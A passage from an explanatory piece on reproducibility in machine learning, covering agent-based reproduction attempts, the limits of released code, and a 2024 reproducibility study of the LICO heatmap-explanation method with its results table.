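The order is the same as in the older papers. Authors still chose how much to release, so the objection about careful authors applies here too. Missing materials don't explain the low figure in the first row, because the researchers had confirmed that the materials were available. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents mostly gave up or settled for a wrong result early. Stronger agents would probably do better at every level of release.

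Recourse Bench cannot separate the two explanations either. A direct test would be to take the 18 methods with code and data, have programmers rewrite a randomly chosen half from the papers alone, and compare the share of matching numbers in each half. The random choice would spread careful authors evenly over both halves.

Released code also has two drawbacks. Pineau and colleagues note that it may contain mistakes, which everyone who reuses it will repeat, so rewriting a method from its description is useful. Matching 32 out of 32 numbers shows that the program produces the published results, but not that it does what the paper describes. Code can also disappear. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* cites an analysis of 14,489 web pages mentioned in paper abstracts, in which the pages had a median lifespan of 9.3 years.

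### LICO, a method with incomplete code

The label "code available" can mean little, as an example from image explanation shows. In 2023, Lei and colleagues introduced LICO, which changes how a network learns so that explainers such as Grad-CAM and RISE produce better heatmaps. During training, it pushes the network's image features toward features that a separate model computes from text naming the object. Lei and colleagues reported better heatmaps and higher accuracy.

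In *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) did not consistently find either improvement. They trained networks with and without LICO and scored the Grad-CAM maps by insertion minus deletion, where higher is better. The scores here are rounded.

| Images | Heatmap score, ordinary training | Heatmap score, LICO | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LICO |
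|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | 28 | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 24 | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Imagenette | 54 | 49 | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet, one fifth of the data | 27 | 20 | 49.8% | 48.2% |

Most accuracy differences are small, and the ImageNet row comes from a single training run. With only 2,500 training images from CIFAR-100, where LICO was supposed to be especially useful, accuracy fell from 28.5% to 18.6%.

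The public code lacked the main training program and one of LICO's two added objectives. In the paper, LICO matches parts of the image with individual words, but the code reduces the whole text to a single list of numbers. Fletcher and colleagues think this makes the second objective meaningless. They tried both the released version of that objective and their own version based on the paper, and neither reproduced the published results.

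Fletcher and colleagues conclude only that the paper and the public code are not enough to reproduce LICO's results. They don't claim that LICO cannot work, because their program may differ from the one behind the original results. A reproduction of SLICE confirmed one main result and questioned another, so readers learned which claim to doubt, but nobody outside the original LICO team can tell whether the method or the missing code is at fault. Fletcher and colleagues wrote to the team for more than four weeks and got no reply, although the incomplete code appeared in the repository after they pointed out that it was missing.
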